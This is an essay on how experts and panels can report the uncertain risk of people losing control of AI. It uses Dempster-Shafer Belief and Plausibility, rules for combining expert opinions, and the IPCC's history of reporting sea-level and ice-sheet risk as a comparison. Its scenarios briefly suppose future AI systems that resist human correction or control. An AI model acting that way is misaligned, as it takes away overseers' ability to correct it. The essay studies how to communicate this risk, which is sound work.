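A researcher who states only the likelihood might say, "There is a 10% chance that people will permanently lose control of AI this century if governments do not intervene" (the figure is invented). This statement gives the event, the deadline and the assumption about governments, and a minister can compare the figure with the cost of a precaution. But it sounds like a figure an insurer would give, so listeners may think that good evidence supports it.

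If the researcher stated only the quality of the evidence, they could say, "There is little evidence on whether people will permanently lose control of AI this century, and researchers disagree about it." This is close to what the IPCC's rules would produce. It avoids false precision, but the researcher could say the same thing whether their estimate was 0.1% or 60%, so it doesn't help the minister choose. Listeners have to guess the likelihood themselves, and some will assume that a danger with little evidence is a small one.

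A researcher could state both the likelihood and the quality of the evidence by saying, "My best estimate is a 10% chance that people will permanently lose control of AI this century if governments do not intervene. The evidence for that estimate is weak, because nobody has tested a system far more capable than today's and researchers disagree about how one would behave. Better evidence could raise or lower my estimate considerably."

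This version keeps the two ratings in separate sentences, as American analysts must, and says "the evidence is weak" instead of "my confidence is low". The last sentence should discourage listeners from treating weak evidence as a reason to lower the figure. Judging by the COVID-19 trials, people would probably trust this version slightly less than the bare 10%, but some of their trust in the bare figure would be undeserved. Nobody has tested these wordings for AI risk.

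One rating for the whole claim can also hide large differences between its parts. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest rating causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. The researcher could separate three questions: whether companies will build systems far more capable than people, whether such systems would resist correction, and how bad it would be if they did. Field's survey suggests that experts disagree sharply about the second question. They might agree much more about the third, but a listener told only that "the evidence is weak" would not learn of this difference.

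The minister also cannot put a word such as "weak" into a calculation. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends that analysts use other tools in addition to subjective probabilities. Belief and Plausibility, two measures from evidence theory, are meant to express the strength of evidence in numbers.

### Grading the evidence on AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment for AI. More than 100 experts contributed to this review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, the report carefully separates risks with strong evidence from matters that remain uncertain. The well-supported risks include scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, all of which are already happening.

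Readers could easily mistake this useful judgement about evidence quality for one about likelihood. Researchers can document fraud because it happens often and the victims survive to report it. Nobody can document a permanent loss of control before it happens, so it would be among the uncertain risks however likely it was.

The report's experts are cautious about likelihood as well. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes their description of AI's overall trajectory as "deeply uncertain". The law firm Wiggin quotes a passage in which they call it "plausible" that progress in AI up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. The passage covers almost every possible outcome without saying which is most likely. This is a fair way to describe shared ignorance, but a reader cannot tell from the word "plausible"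 whether the experts think the three outcomes are about equally likely or have no view on their relative likelihood.

In a full grading system, experts would define a set of levels, give one to each main finding and explain the choice, as the IPCC does. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 to produce regular assessments, could fairly be held to the same requirements. Experts grading a finding about loss of control would also need to specify whether the grade covers today's systems or far more capable ones, because only the evidence about today's systems is direct.

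## Can ignorance be expressed in numbers without a single probability?

In May 2026 Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed that analysts still ask experts how probable an AI catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and that it won't. Analysts could turn the answers into Belief and Plausibility, two numerical measures from the evidence theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

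### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn explains the measures with a six-sided die. You have seen one side with a star and two blank sides, but don't know what is on the other three. You know of one star among six sides, so your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Four sides have or could have a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to name a probability, you could say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

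Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, represents ignorance. Seeing the hidden sides closes the gap. If they turn out to be one star and two blanks, then Belief, Plausibility and probability are all 2/6, and the only uncertainty left is the randomness of the roll.

Ordinary probability has no such gap, because any probability you don't assign to an event must go to its opposite. Lohn gives the example of a murder case in which Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Her accusation gives you a Belief of 80% in his guilt, but doesn't make you 20% sure that he is innocent, since an unreliable witness may still be right. Because you have no evidence of his innocence, the Plausibility of his guilt is 100%.

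### Two ways to say 25%

For AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet, [C, N, I], where C is how certain the expert is of catastrophe, N is how certain they are of no catastrophe, and I is their ignorance. The three add up to 1. In this notation, the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in catastrophe is C, its Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates its probability as C / (C + N).

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 0.25. An expert who gives the first claims to have all the relevant information, like someone who can see every side of a four-sided die and counts one star. Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. An expert who gives the second is more like someone who has seen four sides of a thousand-sided die and found one star. Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997. A minister who hears only "25%" cannot tell which expert gave the estimate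 or whether more research could change it.

Lohn applies this to a Forecasting Research Institute study in which sceptics put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The two groups would then have the same Belief, meaning they agree about the case for expecting extinction, and would disagree only about the case against it and how much is unknown.

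That is a mathematical possibility, and Lohn doesn't claim that it describes the groups. The study suggests that they also weighed the case for extinction differently. The concerned group gave more weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Nobody had asked either group how much it thought it did not know, which is a good reason to ask Lohn's extra questions.

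### Turning evidence back into a probability

Lohn's formula for probability leaves out I, so it treats the missing evidence as if it resembled the evidence at hand. This is reasonable for the die if you saw a random selection of its sides. But the evidence about AI comes from what researchers have been able to study, which is mostly today's systems. The formula is also unstable when ignorance is high. Moving 0.001 from N to C changes [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] to [0.002, 0.002, 0.996] and doubles the probability from 25% to 50%.

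Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, rejected the same formula because it ignores the weight on ignorance and is undefined (zero divided by zero) when ignorance is total. They discuss two alternatives. The even-split method, which Philippe Smets proposed for making decisions, splits I equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe. The plausibility method, which Cobb and Shenoy prefer, divides the Plausibility of catastrophe by the sum of the Plausibilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe. The table applies all three methods to the triplets above.

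| Triplet | Lohn's formula | Even split | Plausibility method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33% | 42% | 44% |
| No ignorance: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| High ignorance: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Possible sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 25% | 33% |
| Possible concerned group: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Total ignorance: [0, 0, 1] | No answer | 50% | 50% |

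Under the even split, the sceptics' 0.1% becomes 25%, and the two groups differ by a factor of two instead of 250. The sceptics would surely object, but anyone who splits ignorance evenly and still arrives at 0.1% can put at most 0.2% on ignorance, which is a bold claim about extinction from AI.

However, the even split has the same defect as the principle of insufficient reason, because its answer depends on how the analyst lists the possibilities. In a footnote to his proposal, Lohn likens ignorance to a starting estimate of 50%, which fits the even split better than his own formula. His formula also turns Mrs Peacock's accusation into a 100% probability of guilt, although he says there is no basis for deciding how far above 80% the probability lies.

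None of the three methods is clearly right, so an analyst cannot reliably convert an expert's triplet into a probability. The analyst also cannot reliably work out the triplet from a probability and one more question, as Lohn suggests doing. His main recommendation, to ask experts separately for the probability and the evidence on each side, avoids this problem.

### Combining two experts

Evidence theory also has rules for combining the views of several experts. Suppose one expert's triplet is [0.15, 0.85, 0] and another's is [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying their certainties of catastrophe gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and multiplying their certainties of no catastrophe gives 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The rest is conflict, which is calculated by multiplying each expert's certainty of catastrophe by the other's certainty of none and adding the results, giving 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

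Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides what remains by 1 − 0.29, or 0.71. The combined triplet is [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance instead, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

The results also depend on what the analyst thinks the experts meant by 15% and 20%. An expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe might be 85% certain that there won't be one, or might have no evidence against it. Lohn also considers an analyst who treats each expert as only 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance. He adds a third method for experts who have studied the same evidence, logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average.

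| What the analyst assumes about the experts | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is evidence against | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
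| The rest is evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The rest is evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Estimates of 15% and 20% from two experts can therefore yield a combined Belief anywhere from 3% to 32% and a Plausibility from 4.2% to 100%. Lohn acknowledges that having several methods with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. He still thinks the AI risk community pays too little attention to how it handles conflicting evidence.

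Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure, because it counts each expert's doubts as a separate piece of evidence against catastrophe. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, also gives 4.2% if both experts started at 50% and found independent evidence that brought them down to 15% and 20%. But if they both started at 1% and independent evidence brought them up to 15% and 20%, that evidence multiplied the odds of catastrophe by about 17 and 25. Bayes' theorem then puts the combined probability at about 81%. An expert's 15% can therefore be evidence for or against catastrophe, depending on what they thought before.

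Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, similarly observed that someone who says they think something is true but are only 20% sure still expects the listener to believe it a little more than before. An analyst who records that remark as [0.2, 0.8, 0] turns mild support into strong opposition. Neither Dempster's rule nor Yager's is well suited to combining AI researchers' judgments, because both rules assume that experts bring independent evidence and AI researchers have mostly read the same papers.

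### The two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In his example, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour, while another gives the same patient a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. As *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example* explains, combining the two opinions with Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain. It is the only diagnosis to which both doctors give any weight, so the rule discards the other 99.99% of the combined weight as conflict and scales the remaining 0.01% up to 100%.

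Yager's rule would leave the tumour at 0.01% and assign 99.99% to ignorance. That is less alarming, but it discards both doctors' judgement that a tumour is very unlikely. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* likewise criticises Yager's rule for giving little specific information. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* includes a rule by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade that does better here, because it assigns most of the conflict to "meningitis or concussion". With only two possibilities, catastrophe and no catastrophe, their rule gives the same result as Yager's, since "one or the other" is just ignorance.

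Dempster's rule has defenders. Nic Wilson, in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, finds Shafer's answer to Zadeh convincing. A good reply is that the example's strange result comes from its strange inputs. Each doctor has completely ruled out the other's diagnosis, so if both are right, only a tumour is left. If the analyst instead treats each doctor as 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives Beliefs of about 47% for meningitis, 47% for concussion and 1% for a tumour, with 5% left as ignorance. R Project's *Zadeh Example* also gets a realistic result from Dempster's rule by modelling the problem differently.

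The reply works only if the analyst notices the problem and can say how reliable each expert is. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* points out that no principled threshold of conflict marks where to stop trusting the rule, since accepting a result when conflict is 0.6999 and rejecting it at 0.7001 would be arbitrary.

Experts on AI often disagree strongly, and some rule out the other side's view completely. Suppose one expert is certain there will be no catastrophe, [0, 1, 0], and another is nearly certain there will be one, [0.99, 0.01, 0]. Dempster's rule gives catastrophe a Belief and Plausibility of zero, so the expert who admits no doubt determines the result. This goes further than the engineering students in Paris, who only gave extra weight to an expert who was certain. Yager's rule gives catastrophe a Belief of zero and a Plausibility of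 99%.

The result of Yager's rule can also depend on the order in which the experts are combined. Suppose a third expert with the triplet [0.2, 0.8, 0] joins the two who said 15% and 20%, and the analyst combines the experts two at a time. Starting with the original two gives a Belief of 6.4% and a Plausibility of 22%. Starting with the two experts who said 20% gives 5.4% and 18%. The difference is small, but someone who wanted a higher or lower figure could choose the order that produced it.

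### Is Belief the number anyone needs?

Lohn notes that even Pearl, a frequent critic, thinks Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language" for describing evidence. But Pearl writes in his next sentence that the methods for combining evidence cannot make use of that richness. He thinks the measures may be useful for recording evidence, but not as a direct basis for decisions.

His main reason is that Belief measures the chance that the evidence is enough to prove a claim, not the chance that the claim is true. A technician mending a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, and the chance of being able to prove it faulty is no substitute. Likewise, a minister wants to know how likely an AI catastrophe is, but a Belief of 0.001 means only that hardly any of the evidence points conclusively to one.

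In an example from Pearl, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Paul will win $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a coin, so Paul's chance of winning is 50%. But Paul's Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails proves that Peter guessed right. If Mary tells Paul what is in the sandwich, his Belief rises to 50%, whether she says ham or turkey. Someone who made decisions using Belief would therefore pay to hear the answer, though it cannot affect his chance of winning.

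Pearl also denies that the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, which is how Lohn presents it. In his example, one of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be. The first asks the jailer to name an innocent man among the other two, and the jailer names the second. If the third is guilty, the jailer had to name the second. If the first is guilty, the jailer could have named either man, and his preference is unknown. The chance that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from zero to 50%, depending on that preference. Dempster's rule puts both Belief and Plausibility at 50%, so the gap disappears although the preference is still unknown.

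Finally, Pearl found that the measures handle conditional knowledge badly, and what researchers know about AI is often conditional. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that serious accidents will increase if companies build systems far more capable than people, and 70% sure that they will increase if companies don't. The researcher should be at least 70% sure that accidents will increase. But the usual way of encoding such rules gives a Belief of only 63% (0.9 × 0.7), because without knowing what companies will do, the researcher needs both rules to prove that accidents will increase.

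These objections apply more to combining and updating evidence than to a single expert's triplet. An analyst can avoid most of them by asking for the strength of evidence on each side and reporting the answers without further arithmetic.

### Compared with a plain range

A probability interval, such as a 1% to 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, is simpler. Its lower and upper limits are both claims about likelihood. Risk analysts have more elaborate versions, such as probability boxes, which put limits on a whole distribution. Belief and Plausibility look like an interval too, and Dempster first interpreted them as one. But Lohn warns that this reading can fail when analysts combine conflicting evidence, and Cobb and Shenoy say that it is incompatible with Dempster's rule. If two experts say 15% and 20%, Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is outside the interval that covers both opinions.

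Intervals can also express some opinions that Belief and Plausibility cannot. Suppose an expert says that AI progress will be slow, moderate or rapid, and that none of the three has more than a 50% chance. This is easy to write as three intervals. In evidence theory, a Plausibility of 50% for slow progress means a weight of 50% on "moderate or rapid", and likewise for the other two. If the expert has no specific evidence for any one outcome, the three weights add up to 150%, which is impossible. Pearl uses an abstract version of this example, although he admits that people can seldom be so precise about the limits of a probability.

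An interval is also easier to use in a decision, such as the minister's choice about a safety test. By contrast, Cobb and Shenoy wrote in 2003 that evidence theory lacked a coherent way to make decisions, which was one of their reasons for converting its results into probabilities. The choice of conversion can determine the policy. The more expensive version of the minister's test was worth buying at any risk above 5%. With the possible sceptics' triplet, Lohn's formula gives a risk of 0.1%, so the minister would reject the test, but the even split gives 25%, so the minister would buy it.

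The one advantage of triplets over intervals is that they can represent learning that starts from complete ignorance. If a person's range for AI catastrophe is 0 to 100%, evidence that doubles the odds hardly changes it, because odds near zero stay near zero and a near-certainty stays near-certain. But a person who starts from the triplet [0, 0, 1] and finds evidence that supports catastrophe with a weight of 0.2 moves to [0.2, 0, 0.8]. This helps explain why some philosophers favour evidence theory. Smith (2022) argues that it does better than imprecise probability at making people's degrees of belief respect the evidence.

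But the numbers in a triplet need reasons, as the ends of a range do. The weight of 1/6 in the die example comes from counting sides, and nobody knows how many outcomes to count for AI. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they have, but they could answer only if they knew what was missing. He calls both kinds of estimate attempts to quantify the unknowable and advises policymakers to be equally sceptical of them. He says experts might be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility because they have had less practice, or better if the reliability of a source is easier to judge than the truth of its claim.

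### What people may hear in "plausible"

Lohn's main aim is to help people think and talk about risk more clearly, rather than to be accurate. He sees it as an advantage that "belief" and "plausibility" are familiar words. But people tend to read familiar words in their ordinary sense, like the readers who took low confidence to mean low probability.

In everyday speech, calling a story plausible implies some reason to believe it. In evidence theory, a claim is fully plausible when there is no evidence against it, even if there is none for it. Total ignorance therefore gives both catastrophe and no catastrophe a Plausibility of 100%. Someone who hears that human extinction is "99.7% plausible" will probably think the speaker expects it, even though the triplet behind the figure could be [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The same expert's Belief of 0.1% sounds like near-total disbelief. A campaigner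 could quote the Plausibility and an AI company the Belief, and both would be quoting the expert correctly.

Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that lead to stronger policies. His proposal works if policymakers react to those numbers because they understand how little evidence there is against a catastrophe, but not if they mistake Plausibility for probability and are frightened by a number that any poorly understood danger could have.

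Ngo's example of an ideal report, "30% true, 20% false, 50% unknown", is a triplet in plain words, with a Belief of 30% and a Plausibility of 80%. It shows the evidence against the claim more openly than the pair of Belief and Plausibility does. But technical terms won't necessarily stop people from counting the unknown share towards one side, as Ngo warned they often do.

Lohn reports no test of how readers understand the measures, and he had not yet seen anyone explore them for AI risk. A simple test would show people his die, give one group the Belief, another the Plausibility, a third both, and a fourth a description of the sides, then ask everyone for the chance of a star. A second question could replace the die with an expert's view of AI and vary the Plausibility while keeping the Belief and the stated probability the same. If people's own probability estimates rose with the Plausibility,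 they would be treating missing evidence as evidence of danger.

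## How did climate scientists report an ice-sheet risk they could not quantify?

No government has yet had to plan with Belief and Plausibility, but coastal planners have long worked from reports on a danger whose probability scientists could not estimate. If the whole West Antarctic ice sheet melted, it would raise sea levels worldwide by about 6 metres. Most of it rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves around its edge hold it back. If warmer air or water weakens the shelves, the ice behind them can flow into the sea faster, but nobody knows by how much.

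Since 1990, the IPCC has tried several ways of telling governments about an ice-sheet risk it could not quantify. Regional panels turned its reports into local projections, which planners used for building codes and flood defences. Researchers can therefore compare what the IPCC meant with what its readers did, which nobody can yet do for a report on AI catastrophe.

### From "unlikely" to "we cannot assess"

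The first three IPCC assessments all treated a rapid ice-sheet collapse as unlikely. Their wording, which Kopp and colleagues reproduce, shows how easily people go from not knowing how large a risk is to offering reassurance about it. In 1995, the IPCC wrote that it knew too little about what might make the ice sheet surge to quantify the risk, then in the next sentence called the likelihood of a major rise in sea level by 2100 low. Its 2001 summary called a large loss of ice very unlikely while admitting that scientists still did not properly understand how the ice moves.

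By 2007 that position was hard to defend, because glaciers at the edges of Greenland and Antarctica had sped up in ways that existing models could not explain. The IPCC (2007) wrote that the extra flow seen between 1993 and 2003 might continue at the same rate, die away, or grow as the world warmed, and that it could not assess the likelihood of any of these outcomes. It did not assess the likelihood of its sea-level projections in general because the records of past sea level were short and uncertain, and because scientists did not know well how large the errors in their land-ice methods might be.

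O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) argue in *The rapid disintegration of projections* that new evidence only partly explains why the IPCC said it could not quantify the ice-sheet risk. They also point to how the IPCC chose people for its writing groups and how those people worked together. If they are right, a different group with the same evidence might have agreed on a range.

### A range with a piece missing

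The 2007 summary for policymakers gave a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, depending on emissions and the climate model. The column header described this as a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". According to the accompanying text, faster ice flow could raise the top of the range by 10 to 20 cm, larger values were possible, and scientists could not give a best estimate or an upper bound.

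Many journalists took the new range as good news. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in the German delegation that helped negotiate the summary, described the confusion on the blog RealClimate (2007). Some articles said the IPCC had cut its projection from 88 cm to 59 cm, and others said to 43 cm. But the 88 cm figure, from 2001, included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice, and the 43 cm figure was the middle of a range, not the top. Calculated on the same basis as the 59 cm, the top of the 2001 range was about 62 cm, which is hardly different.

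The headline number therefore fell mostly because scientists had become less sure about the ice and had moved that uncertainty from the range into the text. A reader who compared only the two numbers would conclude that the danger had shrunk.

The header was also not quite accurate, because the range included a small part of the ice problem. IPCC authors had assumed that the extra ice flow of 1993–2003 would continue unchanged, which added about 3 cm by 2095. Rahmstorf thought the assumption had no scientific basis. The German delegation proposed removing this amount from the table so that readers would know exactly what the range covered, but found no support. One reason IPCC authors gave for keeping it was that they could not recalculate the numbers quickly. Rahmstorf could not work out how much of the 59 cm came from the ice.

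Kopp and colleagues suggest that some users may have planned only for the partial range. This is a conjecture, but a plausible one. An engineer designing a sea wall can use 59 cm, whereas "larger values cannot be excluded" doesn't give a height. In the IPCC's *Projected climate change and its impacts*, which summarises the same findings, the partial range appears beside a column of "likely" ranges for temperature, so a hurried reader could assume that both columns were equally complete. Anyone who copied the numbers into another document could also omit the header.

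Some planners did better because they had specialists who read the IPCC's text as well as its table. British and Dutch assessments compared their own high-end projections with the IPCC's range plus its estimate for faster ice flow.

The decision to give no likelihood divided experts at the time. Some called it courageous, because users expected a likely range and the science could not support one. Others objected that including some ice processes and excluding others would confuse people. Both sides were right, because the IPCC was honest about the limits of its knowledge but published a number that looked complete alongside an unquantified warning.

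### What "likely" meant in 2013

In 2013, IPCC authors went back to giving a "likely" range for sea-level rise. The range covered the middle 90% of their model results, but they called it only "likely" because the models might be wrong in ways that the results did not show. They later explained in a letter to *Science* that there was roughly a one-third chance of the real rise falling outside the range. The IPCC's own scale also allows a smaller chance, since it defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%.

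Kopp and colleagues examined how regional panels interpreted the 2013 numbers. The range was meant to have a probability of about 66%, but of the five panels that used the numbers without an IPCC author to guide them, four took the probability to be 90% and one took it to be at least 66%. The count of five is slightly uncertain because a supplementary table lists one of them, the Dutch panel, as including an IPCC author. Of the eight assessments in that table, only the British one, which did have an IPCC author, used about 66%.

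Misreading the range matters most to people who plan for bad outcomes. If the probability outside the range is split evenly between its two ends, someone who reads it as a 90% range puts the chance of a rise above the top at 5%, when the authors meant about 17%. A town that built its wall to the top of the range would face more than three times the risk it expected of the sea rising above that level.

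The IPCC had also warned that the collapse of Antarctic ice resting below sea level could push the rise substantially above the likely range. It had medium confidence that this would add no more than several tenths of a metre by 2100. It repeated the warning in the text and with the main tables, so it was harder to miss than in 2007. Four of the five panels made some allowance for such a collapse, but only one gave the IPCC's warning as a reason. The others knew about the danger from other research, which suggests that the warning itself had little effect.

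### Scenarios without a probability

British scientists had already taken another approach to the unquantified ice-sheet risk in 2009, when they published a high-end scenario that was physically possible but had no probability attached. They intended it for contingency plans and for deciding what to monitor. It became known as H++, or "high-plus-plus".

California adopted the idea in 2017. Its assessment had columns for the median rise, the likely range, two more extreme percentiles and H++. The H++ scenario came from a US government estimate that the seas could plausibly rise by at most 2.5 metres by 2100. In 2018 the state told planners to use the 83rd percentile if they could accept some risk and H++ if they were extremely averse to it. The 83rd percentile had a 17% chance of being too low.

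People can use H++ in planning without knowing how likely it is. The owner of a beach path that is cheap to move can ignore it, while someone choosing a site for a power station can check whether the station would survive a 2.5-metre rise. But the scenario is not a fixed limit on what is possible. After the IPCC's 2021 report, the American government reduced its highest scenario from 2.5 to 2 metres.

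A high-end scenario can also seem more certain than it is. The scientists who advised Maryland in 2018 had higher projections that relied on a less trusted ice-sheet model. An early draft put these in a table alongside the main projections, but the scientists worried that readers would give both sets equal weight, so they moved the less certain figures into the text just below. Their concern was reasonable, but the history of the 2007 report suggests that fewer people would use the figures once they were outside the table.

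The IPCC's 2021 report presented its own high-end scenario as a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", a description of a chain of physical events and its consequences. In this storyline, the world warms strongly, ice shelves around Antarctica break up earlier than expected, the ice behind them becomes unstable, and Greenland loses ice faster too. Together these could add more than a metre to sea-level rise by 2100. Ngo advises describing how an AI catastrophe could come about, and such a description, like a storyline, gives people something to examine when nobody can defend a probability.

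The summary's chart shows the ice-sheet risk as a dashed line above the likely ranges, so anyone looking at the projections can hardly miss it. In a later version of the chart, the IPCC says the line is not part of a likely range, because the IPCC has low confidence in projections of these ice-sheet processes.

The term "low-likelihood" is unfortunate, however, because few readers will guess that it can mean "likelihood unknown". IPCC authors use it for outcomes whose probability is low or not well known, and Kopp and colleagues say that "not well known" is the relevant part of the definition for the ice. The term therefore makes it easy to repeat the mistake that IPCC authors made in 1995, when they went from being unable to quantify a risk to calling it low.

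### Building a probability box

Alongside the storyline, the 2021 report used probability boxes, which show disagreement between several probability distributions. Suppose Model A and Model B both project sea-level rise by 2100, but only Model B includes rapid ice collapse. The figures below are invented. Under each model, sea-level rise has a 17% chance of being below the 17th percentile and a 17% chance of being above the 83rd percentile.

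| | 17th percentile | Median | 83rd percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 m | 0.7 m | 0.8 m |
| Model B | 0.7 m | 1.0 m | 1.6 m |
| Probability box | 0.6–0.7 m | 0.7–1.0 m | 0.8–1.6 m |

At each percentile, the box covers the range between the two models' estimates. Its outer limits are the lower of the two 17th percentiles, 0.6 metres, and the higher of the two 83rd percentiles, 1.6 metres. Model A gives a 17% chance of a rise below 0.6 metres and almost no chance of one above 1.6 metres. Model B gives a less than 17% chance of a rise below 0.6 metres and a 17% chance of one above 1.6 metres. Both models therefore give at least a 66% chance of a rise between 0.6 and 1.6 metres, and a planner can rely on that without deciding which model is right.

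The width of the box shows how far the models' projections differ. They differ by only 0.1 metres at the 17th percentile but by 0.8 metres at the 83rd, so the models give similar low estimates of the rise but very different high ones.

The same box also gives a range of probabilities for any particular height. If Model A's distribution is bell-shaped, it gives about a 0.2% chance of a rise above 1 metre, while Model B gives 50%, so the box's range is 0.2% to 50%. Averaging the models would give about 25%, which matches neither model and hides their disagreement.

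The IPCC built its 2021 probability boxes from several distributions. For the first box it used two methods that each combined results from many ice-sheet models, and it had medium confidence in that box. For a wider box it added a single model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight, and a study in which ice experts estimated the losses. It had low confidence in the wider box because there was little evidence about cliff collapse and researchers disagreed about it.

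For sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions, the medium-confidence range is 0.63 to 1.01 metres and the low-confidence range is 0.63 to 1.60 metres. Including the disputed processes raises the top of the range by more than half a metre and leaves the bottom unchanged. The IPCC called only the medium-confidence range "likely", but it put both in the chapter's main tables and charts, and one chart shows the low-confidence ranges in lighter shading.

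The IPCC could build low-confidence boxes only for low and very high emissions, while current policies would lead to emissions somewhere in between. Someone also has to choose which distributions go into a box, and one extreme study can make it much wider. Confidence labels help readers see that the wider range depends on weaker evidence, but not decide how much weight to give it.

### How readers have used the 2021 figures

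Kopp and colleagues think the new format will make it harder for users to lose the warning. Many of them worked on the IPCC reports they discuss, so they are not neutral judges, and they say researchers still need to test whether the format works.

A few examples suggest partial success in explaining these confidence ratings to the public. The Hong Kong Observatory publishes both sets of projections, with the low-confidence ones in grey cells, and correctly explains that the likely range has a probability of at least 66% and that the low-confidence range is not a likely range. NZ SeaRise's *shared socioeconomic pathways*, on New Zealand's sea-level website, labels its projections "Medium confidence (moderate polar ice sheet melt)", which presents a rating of the evidence as an amount of melting. A reader could easily take "low confidence" to mean a little melting or a lot, when it means only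 that scientists trust the projection less.

Some users also need a 90% range for sea-level rise, which the 2021 IPCC report does not give. The builder of a nuclear power station, for example, may need to know the level that the sea has only a 5% chance of exceeding, which is the top of such a range. Horton and Grandey later offered a 90% range of 0.5 to 1.9 metres by 2100 under high emissions. This is easier to use than a probability box, but anyone who produces such a range has to decide how far to trust the disputed models, which the IPCC authors had declined to do.

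Prominent high-end figures can also lead people to take excessive precautions. SciTechDaily reports that the glaciologist Mathieu Morlighem considers the physics behind the IPCC's extreme projection inaccurate. He warns that policymakers often look at the high-end risk when they decide whether to build sea walls or move people from low-lying areas. He still expects the ice sheet to retreat rapidly but disputes the size of the worst case. Moving a town because of a faulty model would be a serious mistake, and putting an uncertain figure in the main chart makes that mistake more likely.

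Even so, the greater danger in these reports was that readers would miss the warning. Planners used the numbers in the tables and largely overlooked the words that qualified them, whether in a header, a footnote or a caveat. If a panel on AI put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, "excluding systems that can resist human control", journalists would report the 2%, and within a week many people would believe that experts had examined the whole danger and found it small. Moving the exclusion into a longer footnote would not help. The panel could give a second, wider figure in the same place and rate its evidence as weak, or leave out the 2%.

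### Why ice is an easier case

The climate panel had advantages that an AI panel would lack. Scientists agree on what sea level is and how to measure it in metres. They can also observe the ice directly. According to the Antarctic Environments Portal, satellites have tracked the total mass of the Antarctic ice sheet since 2002. No similar instrument measures how close people are to losing control of AI, and researchers disagree about what such an instrument should measure.

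An AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so a probability box for it has no heights or percentiles. If one expert says 1% and another says 40%, the box is the interval from 1% to 40%. A full box would make more sense for a quantity such as the year in which AI first does a specified task without help. It could show whether researchers disagree more about the earliest date or the latest, but not the chance of a catastrophe.

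Scientists also understand the physics of ice well enough to say what they left out. Ice flows downhill under its own weight, floating shelves hold it back, and warm water melts those shelves. Scientists disagree about particular processes, such as whether tall cliffs collapse, but a partial model is still useful for the rest. Thermal expansion and melting mountain glaciers account for most of the projected rise in the 2007 table, and scientists can estimate both fairly well. For AI, the disputed part may be nearly the whole risk, so a figure that excluded loss of control could leave out most of what people wanted to know.

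Climate scientists also have some guidance from the past. About 125,000 years ago, when polar temperatures were similar to those that continued warming could bring, sea level was 4 to 6 metres higher than in the twentieth century. Researchers assessing AI risk have no comparable record of a civilisation that built machines more capable than itself.

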